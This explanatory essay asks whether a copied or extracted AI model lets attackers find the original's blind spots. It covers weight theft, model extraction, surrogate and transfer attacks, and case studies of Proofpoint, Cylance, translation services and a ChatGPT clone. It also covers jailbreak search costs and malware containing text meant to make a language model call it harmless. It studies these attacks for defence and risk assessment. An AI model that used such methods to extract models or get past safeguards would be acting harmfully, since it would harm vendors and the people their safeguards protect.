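# Cloned AI models: whether a copy reveals the original's blind spots to attackers, and what a vendor can do about it

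## Copied models and blind spots

Many companies that build AI models keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers send requests and get answers back. These companies need to guard the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the vendor. People still copy models, either by stealing the weights or by training a new model on the original's answers.

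Suppose a company sells a model that marks customers' scanned invoices as genuine or forged, and a fraudster obtains a copy and runs it on his own computer. He can test a hundred thousand forgeries on it overnight without anyone knowing, whereas each test on the company's service would cost him a fee, leave a record and perhaps get his account closed. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists such offline analysis, beyond the original's access controls and usage limits, among the harms of copying. Sooner or later the fraudster finds a kind of forgery that the copy accepts. Whether he can profit from it depends on whether the original accepts it too and, if so, whether the company can repair the fault or stop the service in time.

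An attacker is looking for a blind spot, a kind of input on which a model reliably fails and which the vendor does not know about or has not yet repaired. A single misread invoice is only an error, but a model that passes nearly every forgery with a handwritten total has a blind spot. The term appears in a 2013 paper on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed that a classifier could recognise a photograph correctly and then fail on the same photograph after a change too small to see. It describes these failures as lying in low-probability pockets, which random sampling around a picture hardly ever hits but a simple optimisation procedure finds. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial input. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its vendor meant to prevent.

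A vendor can test its model on many ordinary inputs and still miss faults that a directed search would find. How well an attacker can search depends on his access to the model. A customer of the invoice service has black-box access, which means he can only send scans and read verdicts. With white-box access, he could also inspect the weights and compute with them, for instance to work out which small change to a scan would push the verdict furthest towards "genuine". Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, pointed out that copying a model turns black-box access into white-box access, because the attacker can inspect everything inside the copy even though he can't see inside the original.

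### Four ways to come by a copy

Theft of the weights gives the most complete copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, found that a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the plan by which the weights fit together) and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND counted at least one and perhaps two permanent leaks of leading models, based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Newer evidence on how well vendors guard their weights is thin. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people as saying that both companies stood at or just below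 level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, but Reuters could not verify the claim.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets every blind spot the model had at the time of the theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can also reveal part of the design work behind them, so the thief may gain some of the vendor's know-how too.

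A thief who copies a model does not get the whole service. The vendor surrounds its model with safeguards, meaning everything that limits misuse. If a user asks a chatbot to write a computer virus, the model may refuse because it was trained to. A classifier, a separate and smaller model that screens requests and answers, may block the request before the chatbot processes it. Staff who monitor the logs may close the account. Only the trained refusal is stored in the weights, so a thief can test the copied model thoroughly and still not know whether the classifier would stop his attack on the original. The safeguards do little to limit what he can do with the copy on his own machine. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says that once users hold a model's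 weights, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

A vendor can also give away the weights unintentionally by shipping the model inside a product. Many phone apps include their own model so that they can work on the device, and anyone who installs the app has the file. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, and that attackers could extract 66% of the models in apps that did protect them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that a tool named DeMistify could run the models outside their apps for 1,250 of the 1,511 top mobile apps in the tool's evaluation.

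A model extracted from an app is the original model, but its compiled form can run but doesn't allow the calculations a white-box attack needs. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Liu, 2024) describes a framework that converts the compiled file back into one that allows them. Attacks computed on the recovered model succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks prepared on a stand-in model, and their alterations were a hundred times smaller. These results concern small models. RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, at terabytes, far too much for a phone.

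The usual way to copy a large model that stays on the vendor's servers is model extraction, which means building the copy from the model's answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases: the attacker writes prompts, records the answers, and trains a model on the pairs, often starting from a smaller existing model. In the survey's notation, the original gives the answer M(x) to a prompt x, and training looks for the copy M′ that minimises the sum of the discrepancies L(M′(x), M(x)) over all N pairs. That sum doesn't include the correct answers, so training rewards the copy for repeating the original's mistakes, but only on the prompts the attacker used. On other prompts, the copy generalises in its own way.

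Copying a model can take little data. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that recognised digits in photographs of house numbers. Using the original's answers to only 250 images, plus further images without answers, they trained a copy that reached 95.8% accuracy. The original, trained on 73,257 labelled images, reached 97.4%. Digits are an easy case, and language models take far more data. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and AI companies use it every day to make cheaper versions of their own models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*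 (2026) reports that US security agencies attributed distillation attacks to six China-based companies in September 2026.

Someone who extracts a model gets full white-box access to a copy, not to the original. The copy has different weights, often fewer of them, but gives similar answers. Zhao and colleagues write that recovering all of a model's weights from its answers remains impractical when the model has billions of them.

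The last route is to download an openly published relative of the closed model, which requires no theft and no queries. Jagielski and colleagues mention two ways such relatives arise. A vendor may publish a smaller distilled version of its own model, or it may build the closed model by further training a public one. *NeuroDeX* cites work by Huang and colleagues, who designed attacks on models in Android apps by comparing them with models on TensorFlow Hub, a public library. Distillation by other developers may be a newer source of relatives. Zhao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that many well-known models, some of them open, show a high degree of distillation from the leading commercial ones. If so, an attacker can download the result of someone else's extraction. He then has all the relative's weights and can use them freely, but he cannot know in advance how many faults it shares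 with the target.

### Surrogates and transfer

The fraudster prepares his attack on one model, called the surrogate, and uses it on another. If a forgery he perfected on the surrogate also passes the company's service, the attack transfers. The surrogate doesn't have to be a copy of the company's model. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) recounts that research in 2013 found that adversarial inputs made for one network often fooled another with a different architecture and different training data. An attacker could therefore train any network on the same task, or take an openly licensed one, and practise on that.

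Attacks do not always transfer between models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives examples in which transfer does not occur, and suggests that it might be possible to defend a model against attacks prepared on other models even if it remained open to direct ones. Liu's 10.23% is an example of how badly a stand-in can do. If any surrogate worked equally well, attackers would have no reason to copy the original. A copy is useful to an attacker only if it fails on the same inputs as the original, which is a separate matter from how well it performs in general.

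### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues base their account of model extraction on the distinction between a copy's accuracy and its fidelity. Write O(x) for the original's answer to an input x, C(x) for the copy's answer, and y for the correct one. The copy's accuracy is the probability that C(x) = y. Its fidelity is the probability that C(x) = O(x), whether or not O(x) is right. They call the copy functionally equivalent if C(x) = O(x) for every possible input. Even a functionally equivalent copy may have different weights from the original. In the common type of network they studied, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it changes no answers, so an attacker can't tell from answers alone which of the two networks the vendor has.

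Whether a thief wants accuracy or fidelity depends on his goal, as Jagielski and Papernot (2020) argue in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, a blog post about the same work. Someone who only wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, needs accuracy and is better off without the original's errors. Someone doing reconnaissance for an attack needs fidelity, including to the original's errors.

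The invoice model shows the difference. Say that the company's model and three copies of it each check the same 100 invoices.

| | Original | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forgeries with handwritten totals | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 10 forgeries on faded paper | right | right | wrong | right |
| 80 other invoices | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
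| Fidelity to the original | – | 100% | 80% | 90% |

A and B are equally accurate, so a rival who wanted a product could sell either, but only A helps a fraudster. When he tests A, he discovers that forgeries with handwritten totals get past it, and they get past the company's model too. B misses forgeries on faded paper, but when he prints a stack of them, the company's model catches every one. C is the best product of the three, but it gives him no leads.

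C also shows why a single fidelity figure can mislead. It agrees with the original on 90 invoices out of 100, more than B does, but shares none of the original's errors. An attacker needs agreement on the inputs that the original gets wrong, which are normally a small part of any test. Jagielski and colleagues allowed for this by defining fidelity relative to a chosen set of inputs, and noted that someone preparing adversarial inputs would care more about fidelity on altered inputs than on natural ones.

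They also measured how closely a trained copy can match the original. Using Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing, they gave the attacker every advantage, including the original's exact training data, and trained ten copies. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial inputs made with the original, and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Fixing the random choices made during training barely helped on the ordinary pictures, because small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic were enough to make two training runs produce different results.

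Because the models were only about 90% accurate, 93.4% agreement still leaves many of the original's errors uncopied. If the original and a copy are each wrong on 10 pictures in 100 and disagree on 6.6, the copy repeats between a third and two thirds of the original's errors, depending on how often both are wrong in different ways. That is plenty for an attacker who can tolerate some failed attempts, but it is weak evidence that any particular fault carries over. The researchers used a small model and a small dataset for speed, so the percentages should not be applied to a language model of 2026. The disagreement has a more general cause, which is that a copy trained on the original's answers learns the same task but may decide doubtful cases differently. To get past that limit, Jagielski and colleagues had to abandon training and recover the weights directly, which they managed for two-layer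 networks.

How closely a copy matches the original therefore depends heavily on which of the four routes the attacker used. Stolen weights, and weights taken out of a product, match the original completely until the vendor changes it. An extracted copy matches it partly, and best on inputs similar to the attacker's queries. A public relative may match it closely or hardly at all.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a vendor should fear. Some think a copy puts the vendor at risk because an attacker can search it privately for faults that also work on the vendor's public service. Others think it adds little, since attackers already find faults through the ordinary service or with public models. Still others think the danger is the clone itself, not attacks on the original, because whoever holds the clone can use it. The disagreement comes down to four questions: what testing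 a copy can show, whether the faults found there exist in the original, whether the vendor can fix a fault in time, and whether it could shut down its service if it had to.

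## The view that a copy exposes its vendor

The argument that a copy endangers the original has four premises:

1. An attacker can get a copy.
2. He can test it without limit and without the vendor seeing.
3. The flaws he finds in it also exist in the original.
4. He can use them before the vendor repairs them.

The argument depends on all four. If the invoice company's own model catches the forgeries that the copy passes, or if the company has since retrained its model, the fraudster has wasted his search.

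An attacker who has a copy of a model has white-box access to that copy. Hardly anyone doubts that an attacker can copy a small model with a narrow task. This is less certain for a large language model, because an extracted copy reproduces only part of what the original does. RAND's *Model Extraction*, part of a security guide, rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate. It describes extraction as relatively easy where the vendor has no access controls or query limits, and harder but still feasible where the model's outputs are complex.

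Testing on a private copy gives an attacker time, since failed attempts use almost no resources and alert nobody. This is the least disputed premise, but it has gaps. The vendor may notice the queries needed to extract the copy, and the copy lacks any safeguards the vendor runs outside the model, so private tests don't cover them.

Most of the dispute is about whether the original shares the copy's flaws. If it doesn't, the attacker has learned only about his own model. This doubt applies to extracted copies, not to stolen weights. A high rate of shared flaws in one experiment may not hold for another kind of model.

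If an attacker searches for a flaw in private, the vendor may not learn of it until he uses it. Vendors also dispute that an attacker can strike before they repair the flaw, since they can retrain the model, add a rule or close an account, but they can only repair a flaw they know about.

### The argument in its holders' words

According to RAND's guide, stolen models may serve as safe "training ranges" where attackers look for vulnerabilities before they turn to the original. RAND rates the consequences of extraction as high, but that rating also covers lost revenue, lost intellectual property and damage to the vendor's reputation.

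The fullest version of this view comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is still updated, has a category called AI attack staging for everything an attacker does to prepare, such as training a surrogate or making adversarial inputs. *ATLAS* warns that some of this work happens offline and is therefore "difficult to mitigate". MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* covers an attacker who has the whole model, and who can therefore prepare his attack and check that it works where the vendor will find it hard to detect him.

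An attacker without the weights can use a surrogate, which MITRE calls a proxy. According to MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, the attacker may train one on similar data, replicate the target through its public interface, or use an existing model, and any of these allows them to simulate complete access "in a fully offline manner". MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* describes a close replica as "a valuable resource in staging the attack".

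MITRE is more cautious about whether the attack then works. According to *Black-Box Transfer*, if the surrogates are close enough to the target, an attack that works on them will likely work on the target too. MITRE doesn't define "close enough", and the results of the experiments below vary by model.

### Where the argument comes from

Attackers who wanted to exploit the transfer that researchers observed in 2013 at first needed either inside knowledge of the target or a large set of labelled examples to train a stand-in. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker needs neither. The attacker in the paper sees only the label a service returns, such as "7" for a picture of a handwritten digit.

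The attacker begins with a small set of pictures, has the service label them, and trains a surrogate on the answers. He uses the surrogate's weights to work out which changes to a picture would most affect its answer, then asks the service about pictures changed in that way. This concentrates his queries where the answer is about to change, which is where he most needs to know how the service decides. When the researchers queried with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. After several rounds, he uses existing methods to prepare adversarial inputs on the surrogate and sends them to the service.

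The researchers tested this on services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which automatically trained a model on data that customers uploaded. They uploaded a standard collection of handwritten digits, so they knew the training data, but they did not use that knowledge in the attack and could not see the models' weights. MetaMind's model read 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly. The surrogate read only 81.20% correctly, yet MetaMind's model misread 84.24% of the altered pictures that the researchers made using the surrogate. With just 800 queries to each of the other two services, they got Amazon's model to misread 96.19% of altered pictures and Google's to misread 88.94%.

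These rates became the standard evidence that hiding a model behind a service doesn't protect it. The services were commercial, but the models belonged to the researchers' own accounts and nobody relied on them. Recognising digits is also an easy task, and the alterations were fairly strong. Each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the researchers judged the digits still readable. Weaker alterations transferred much less well. In a test against a model on the researchers' own machine, the rate fell from 85.22% for a change of 0.5 to 22.35% for a change of 0.25.

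The surrogate didn't need to be very accurate. In one version of the MetaMind test, the researchers drew the starting digits themselves on a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogate was only 67.00% accurate, but 78.72% of its attacks still worked. On traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42%. This makes the attack easier, but it also suggests that many of the faults may be common to most models that do the same task, in which case the attacker hardly needs a copy. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that adversarial inputs carried over even between models built by different techniques.

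Papernot and colleagues also found a way to stop most attacks from transferring. They trained a digit model on strongly altered pictures, along with ordinary ones, and then attacked it through a surrogate. The attacks fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time and the original 1.31% of the time. An attacker testing that surrogate would have found thousands of apparent faults, almost none of which the original had. Stronger alterations in the attack raised the original's failure rate to 10.30%, and a model trained on weaker alterations still failed on up to 71.25% of attacks. Another common defence, which hides how the model responds to small changes, failed because the attacker could get that information from the surrogate, which didn't have the defence.

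### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint sells software that keeps spam out of company mailboxes. In 2019 the product wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide from readers. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that used collected scores to build what they called a copy-cat model.

The copy was valuable for what it revealed about individual words. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a record based on MITRE's catalogue, reports that Proofpoint gave each word in an email a numerical score, and that the researchers used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that scored better on the live system and passed undetected. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the same account in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent confirmation. MITRE classes the case as an exercise,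 meaning that it was carried out by researchers, not criminals.

The US standards agency NIST listed the problem in the public register of software vulnerabilities on 30 March 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes a product that outsiders could copy, using the copy to learn how to write emails that "receive preferable scores". Neither that entry nor Proofpoint's reply gives a figure for how closely the copy matched the original.

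In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that every version of its email protection was affected but disputed how useful the copy was. Pearce and Landers had modelled an interim score, which the product didn't use directly to block spam. The engine behind that score looked only for spam, while other parts of the product dealt with viruses. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and Proofpoint said the researchers' technique wouldn't work on it. The company rated the vulnerability's severity at 3.7 out of 10.

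Proofpoint's strongest reply was that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so an attacker who had studied yesterday's scores might find that they no longer applied. But the company doesn't say how often it retrained the scoring model that was copied, and new rules can leave that model's behavior unchanged. To limit access to the scores, Proofpoint advised customers to configure the product so that outsiders couldn't obtain scored messages by writing to nonexistent addresses, and said they could also remove the scores from their email headers. These measures make it harder to build another copy, but they don't fix a fault that someone has already found.

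### Cylance's antivirus software

Cylance sold antivirus software that relied on a neural network to tell malicious files from harmless ones. The model came with the product, so anyone who installed it had a copy. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which described how the firm's researchers had got the model to run outside the product.

Because they had the actual model, the copy was exact. They ran a modified version of a well-known hacking tool through it and got the same score the product had logged. They could also see that the model measured 7,000 features of a file and reduced them to one score, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. The model favoured files that resembled a particular video game. According to SC Media, this bias arose because Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on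 a list of exceptions, perhaps to avoid false alarms.

Malicious files that imitated certain features of the game therefore looked harmless. The hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999. Skylight reported that its method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. It also ran altered files on computers protected by Cylance to check that no other part of the product would stop them.

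Cylance disputed the firm's description of the method as a "universal bypass", and SecurityWeek reported that Cylance played down the impact. The objection had some basis. The researchers reported a success rate of about 85%, while Cylance's internal tests found 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws. According to the notice, the attack would take little effort at either rate. A method that sometimes fails is still useful to an attacker who can alter the file and try again.

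Cylance repaired the flaw quickly. Skylight had not warned the company before publishing on 18 July, as Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, so Cylance learned of the problem that day. On 21 July it sent customers an automatic update that added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

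The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop Skylight Cyber's particular trick and make similar ones harder to find, but doubted that it had solved the underlying problem. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. On 7 September Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition, and that it had not been able to check the fix for businesses.

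Of the three products, Cylance's fits the argument best. Skylight had an exact copy, found a blind spot that Cylance didn't know about, and used it successfully on the live product. Cylance sent out an update three days after Skylight made the flaw public, but its response to a criminal would have looked slower, because a criminal would have kept the flaw secret and Cylance could have begun work only after somebody noticed the attacks. Because Skylight's copy was exact, its success isn't evidence of how well a copy made by extraction would have done.

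MITRE's catalogue has another case where the attackers had the real model. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes a red team (testers who act as attackers) that prepared adversarial inputs offline using the target model and its data. The team checked the inputs through the live service's interface, then used them successfully against the service.

### Three commercial translation services

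Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran without access to the models' weights. They made a copy of each service by having it translate millions of sentences and training a model on the results. They estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

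The researchers scored the copies with BLEU, a standard measure, from 0 to 100, of how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. They compared the copies' output with human translations to measure quality, and with the service's own output to measure fidelity. They then looked for small changes to the input that would flip a word in the copy's translation to its opposite, and for nonsense text that the copy would translate as something offensive. The last two rows of the table show what share of the attacks that worked on the copy also worked on the live service.

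| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the original (BLEU) | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Quality of the copy (BLEU) | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Fidelity of the copy to the original (BLEU) | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Word flips that transferred | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Nonsense inputs that transferred | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The copies were nearly as good as the originals and quite faithful to them. For comparison, two translation models trained on the same data from different random starting points scored only 62.1 against each other in a smaller experiment. Even so, more than three quarters of the attacks failed on the live services. Fidelity was a poor guide to which attacks would work, since Systran's copy was the most faithful of the three but its nonsense inputs worked least often. Jagielski and colleagues found the same with pictures of clothing.

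To measure how much the copying helped, Wallace and his co-authors prepared the same kind of attack on a translation model they had trained on public data, without imitating another model. These attacks worked on Google's service 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those from the copy. If each attempt is independent and the copy's rate is 17.5%, an attacker needs about six attempts on average for one success with the copy, and about eleven without it. That difference matters little where a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker, as in a free translation service. It would matter more against a vendor that closes accounts after a few suspicious requests.

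Attacks that work on only one sentence are of limited use, but the researchers also looked for full blind spots, meaning phrases that would cause a failure in any sentence they were attached to. One phrase made Bing leave out part of the text in 76 of 100 test sentences. Another made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its earlier output, with a score of 5.46 when the two were compared. Random fragments of the same length left that score at around 60, so the added text alone doesn't explain the damage. The researchers tested each method on only one service, which is too little to establish a general rate, but the results suggest that a broad flaw may carry over even when most individual attacks don't.

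The researchers reported the faults to all three companies and proposed a defence, and their paper records no repair. The defence picks, from many acceptable translations, one that would mislead a model being trained on it. In a trial on the researchers' own models, the strongest version cut the share of attacks that transferred from 38% to 27%. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data already shared 11.5% of attacks, so no defence against copying could have brought the rate down to zero. The defence also made translations slightly worse for honest customers and required more computing for every request.

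### Has a rival done this to a language model service?

None of the incident records and studies cited above documents a rival AI company using a clone to attack a language model service. The accusations of distillation against Chinese companies concern the copying itself. MITRE added twelve cases to its catalogue between December 2025 and March 2026 (numbers 42 to 53 in the July 2026 version), and none describes such an attack. Most involve malicious instructions hidden in content that a chatbot or AI agent reads, poisoned software tools, or malware that uses a language model.

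This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. If the premise about private testing is right, the victim sees only the finished attack and can't tell whether someone rehearsed it on a clone. A vendor that did find out might also choose not to disclose it. Still, anyone who presents the danger as an established practice among AI companies needs to cite a case, but the best-known cases came from researchers.

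The closest example is also a researchers' test. Mindgard's *Model Leeching* (2025) describes how the security company cloned one skill, answering questions about short passages of text, from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. With about $50 of queries, the researchers trained a much smaller model that gave exactly the same answer as the original 73% of the time. An attack they tuned on the clone succeeded against the original 11% more often than one tuned directly on the original.

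That improvement is interesting because it is measured against ordinary access, which a realistic attacker would otherwise use. But Mindgard sells protection against such attacks and was describing its own study. The clone was trained to answer reading questions, not to copy the original's refusals, so the result is little help in judging whether a clone would make jailbreaks easier. Later work on transfer between language models is more relevant to that question.

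### Why filters are easier to attack than chat services

Proofpoint's and Cylance's products were both filters, which take in an email or a file and return a verdict. MITRE has a separate entry for fooling such a model into missing what it should detect. It lists the technique under predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, and not under AI that generates text.

A filter gives the attacker a clear signal. Proofpoint put a score in the email header and Cylance put one in a log, so an attacker could see whether a change had helped even before anything got past the filter. A copy that has to learn only a score or a yes-or-no answer is also easier to train than one that has to learn how a chatbot would reply to any request. An attack on a chatbot produces text, and the attacker has to judge whether it is useful, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give a wrong or useless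 answer.

Email filters also have to accept messages from strangers. A spammer doesn't need an account with Proofpoint, so the company may have no account to close. A chat service can require identification, log requests and close accounts. It can also screen requests with classifiers that a copy of the model doesn't include.

Antivirus software has an added problem because the vendor gives customers the model itself. Skylight Cyber noted that such products appealed to buyers partly because the model could go years without an update. An unchanged model gives attackers plenty of time to use what they have found. The vendor of a chat service keeps the model on its own servers and can replace it for everyone at once if it knows what to fix.

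The difference lies in the model's job, not its type. If a company uses a language model to screen files for malware, the model has to read whatever an attacker gives it and return a simple verdict, as Cylance's did. Attackers have begun trying to fool such models. MITRE's catalogue records malware that Check Point Research discovered in June 2025, which contained text apparently meant to get a language model to report it as harmless. The text didn't work on the models Check Point tested, and the malware looked unfinished.

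## The view that a copy adds little to an attack

People who hold this view can accept that private testing finds real flaws, but they object that the attacker would have got in anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) provides a way to measure this. It examines whether publishing a model's weights makes fraud, hacking and other misuse worse by looking at marginal risk, which is the risk the published model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older technology. For a copied model, this means comparing an attacker who has the copy with one who has only the vendor's service and whatever models he can download.

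Suppose the fraudster needs n attempts to find a forgery that the invoice service accepts, and each attempt costs him c, including fees and the replacement of closed accounts. Searching on the live service then costs him n × c. With a copy, he can search in private for almost nothing and pays c only when he tries a forgery on the live service. If a share t of the forgeries that the copy accepts also work on the service, he needs 1/t live attempts on average. The copy therefore saves him money if it costs less than c × (n − 1/t).

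The live search would cost $3,000 if it took 20,000 attempts at 15 cents each (both figures are invented). If the fraudster's findings transferred from his copy to the original as often as the nonsense inputs did for Google's translation service, he would need about six live attempts, costing less than a dollar. A copy can therefore save a lot of money if the live search is long, but it saves nothing if the first few attempts would succeed anyway.

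### Searching the live service

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly got past leading models' safeguards using only prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of doing so at $58 for the weakest of four models and over $14,000 for the two strongest, which withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. An attacker has little reason to use a copy to save $58, but at $14,000 a copy starts to look worthwhile. However, much of the protection may sit outside the model, where a copy doesn't help, and a separate bypass of Claude Fable 5, one of the two strongest, came from prompting the model itself.

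Searching a live model for jailbreaks also seems to be getting harder, at least for some models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse on the newer one. If that continues, direct attack will become a weaker alternative to copying.

The main reply to this argument is that a vendor can watch an attacker search for weaknesses in the live model, but not in a copy. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and an outsider who sent that many suspicious requests would risk losing his accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini, Google's language model, reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised the campaign while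 it was under way. A vendor learns nothing from a failed attack on a private copy, but Google uses what it learns from malicious activity to strengthen its classifiers and the model, so a failed attack on the live service can make the next one harder.

A vendor can also mislead a suspected attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), US security agencies suggest moving suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. If a vendor did the same to someone looking for flaws, that person would be testing the wrong model.

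Bans work less well against people with a large supply of accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from, and systems that switch to another route when a vendor blocks one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals used one stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, for roughly three weeks. They were attacking other organisations, not looking for flaws in Anthropic's model, but they would have had time to do so.

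Vendors can also notice extraction. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models, so an attacker who builds a copy to avoid attention may first attract more of it than searching the original directly would. Help Net Security lists signs of such campaigns, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once.

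But the requests differ in content. Someone copying a model's coding ability sends coding problems, as many honest customers do, while someone testing its refusals has to keep asking for forbidden things. A vendor that detects the copying can close the accounts, but it can't stop later tests on the copy or see their results. If the attacker stole the weights or downloaded a relative of the model, the vendor had no requests to detect.

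### Practising on a public model

An attacker can also test privately for free on a model with published weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the best open model available and the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. The gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher.

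Epoch AI said its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two leading open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

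These figures matter less to this dispute than they seem to, because they measure how well models perform, not how closely one model reproduces another's errors. A public model that is a year behind might share exactly the flaw the attacker is looking for. Since the attacker can already download a model that is nearly as capable as the original, a clone has to match the original's errors more closely than that model does to be useful.

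If a share s of the findings from a public model and a share t of those from a copy work on the original, the attacker needs on average 1/s live attempts with the public model and 1/t with the copy. The copy therefore saves him c × (1/s − 1/t), where c is the cost of a live attempt. The length of the search, n, doesn't affect the saving because he can search either model in private. At the rates that Wallace and his co-authors found for Google's service, the copy saved between five and six live attempts. At 15 cents an attempt, that is 85 cents. If each attempt cost him an account worth $500, the saving would be about $2,800.

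Even the large difference Liu found between recovered app models and stand-ins amounts to about nine attempts. This supports the sceptics better than the argument from live search does, but the arithmetic assumes that every finding has the same independent chance of working. If the flaw the attacker needs doesn't exist in any public model, s is zero, and the attacker can find the flaw only by using a copy or searching the original. A specialised model such as the invoice company's may have many flaws like that, because nobody has published a model trained on the company's archive.

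Some public models may already be partial copies of closed ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese company Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 with open weights on 16 July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. If the agencies are right, an attacker who wants a partial copy of Fable 5 can download K3 and has little reason to send Anthropic millions of questions to make another.

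An attacker might still prefer to make his own copy. The agencies list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among Moonshot's sources as well as Anthropic's, so K3 may have picked up behaviors from several models. The abilities they name include software engineering and mathematics, but someone preparing a jailbreak would want a copy that reproduces Claude's refusals. If he made his own, he could choose questions close to the safeguards he hoped to defeat. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), so running even a free copy requires expensive hardware or a rented service.

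### What a rival stands to gain

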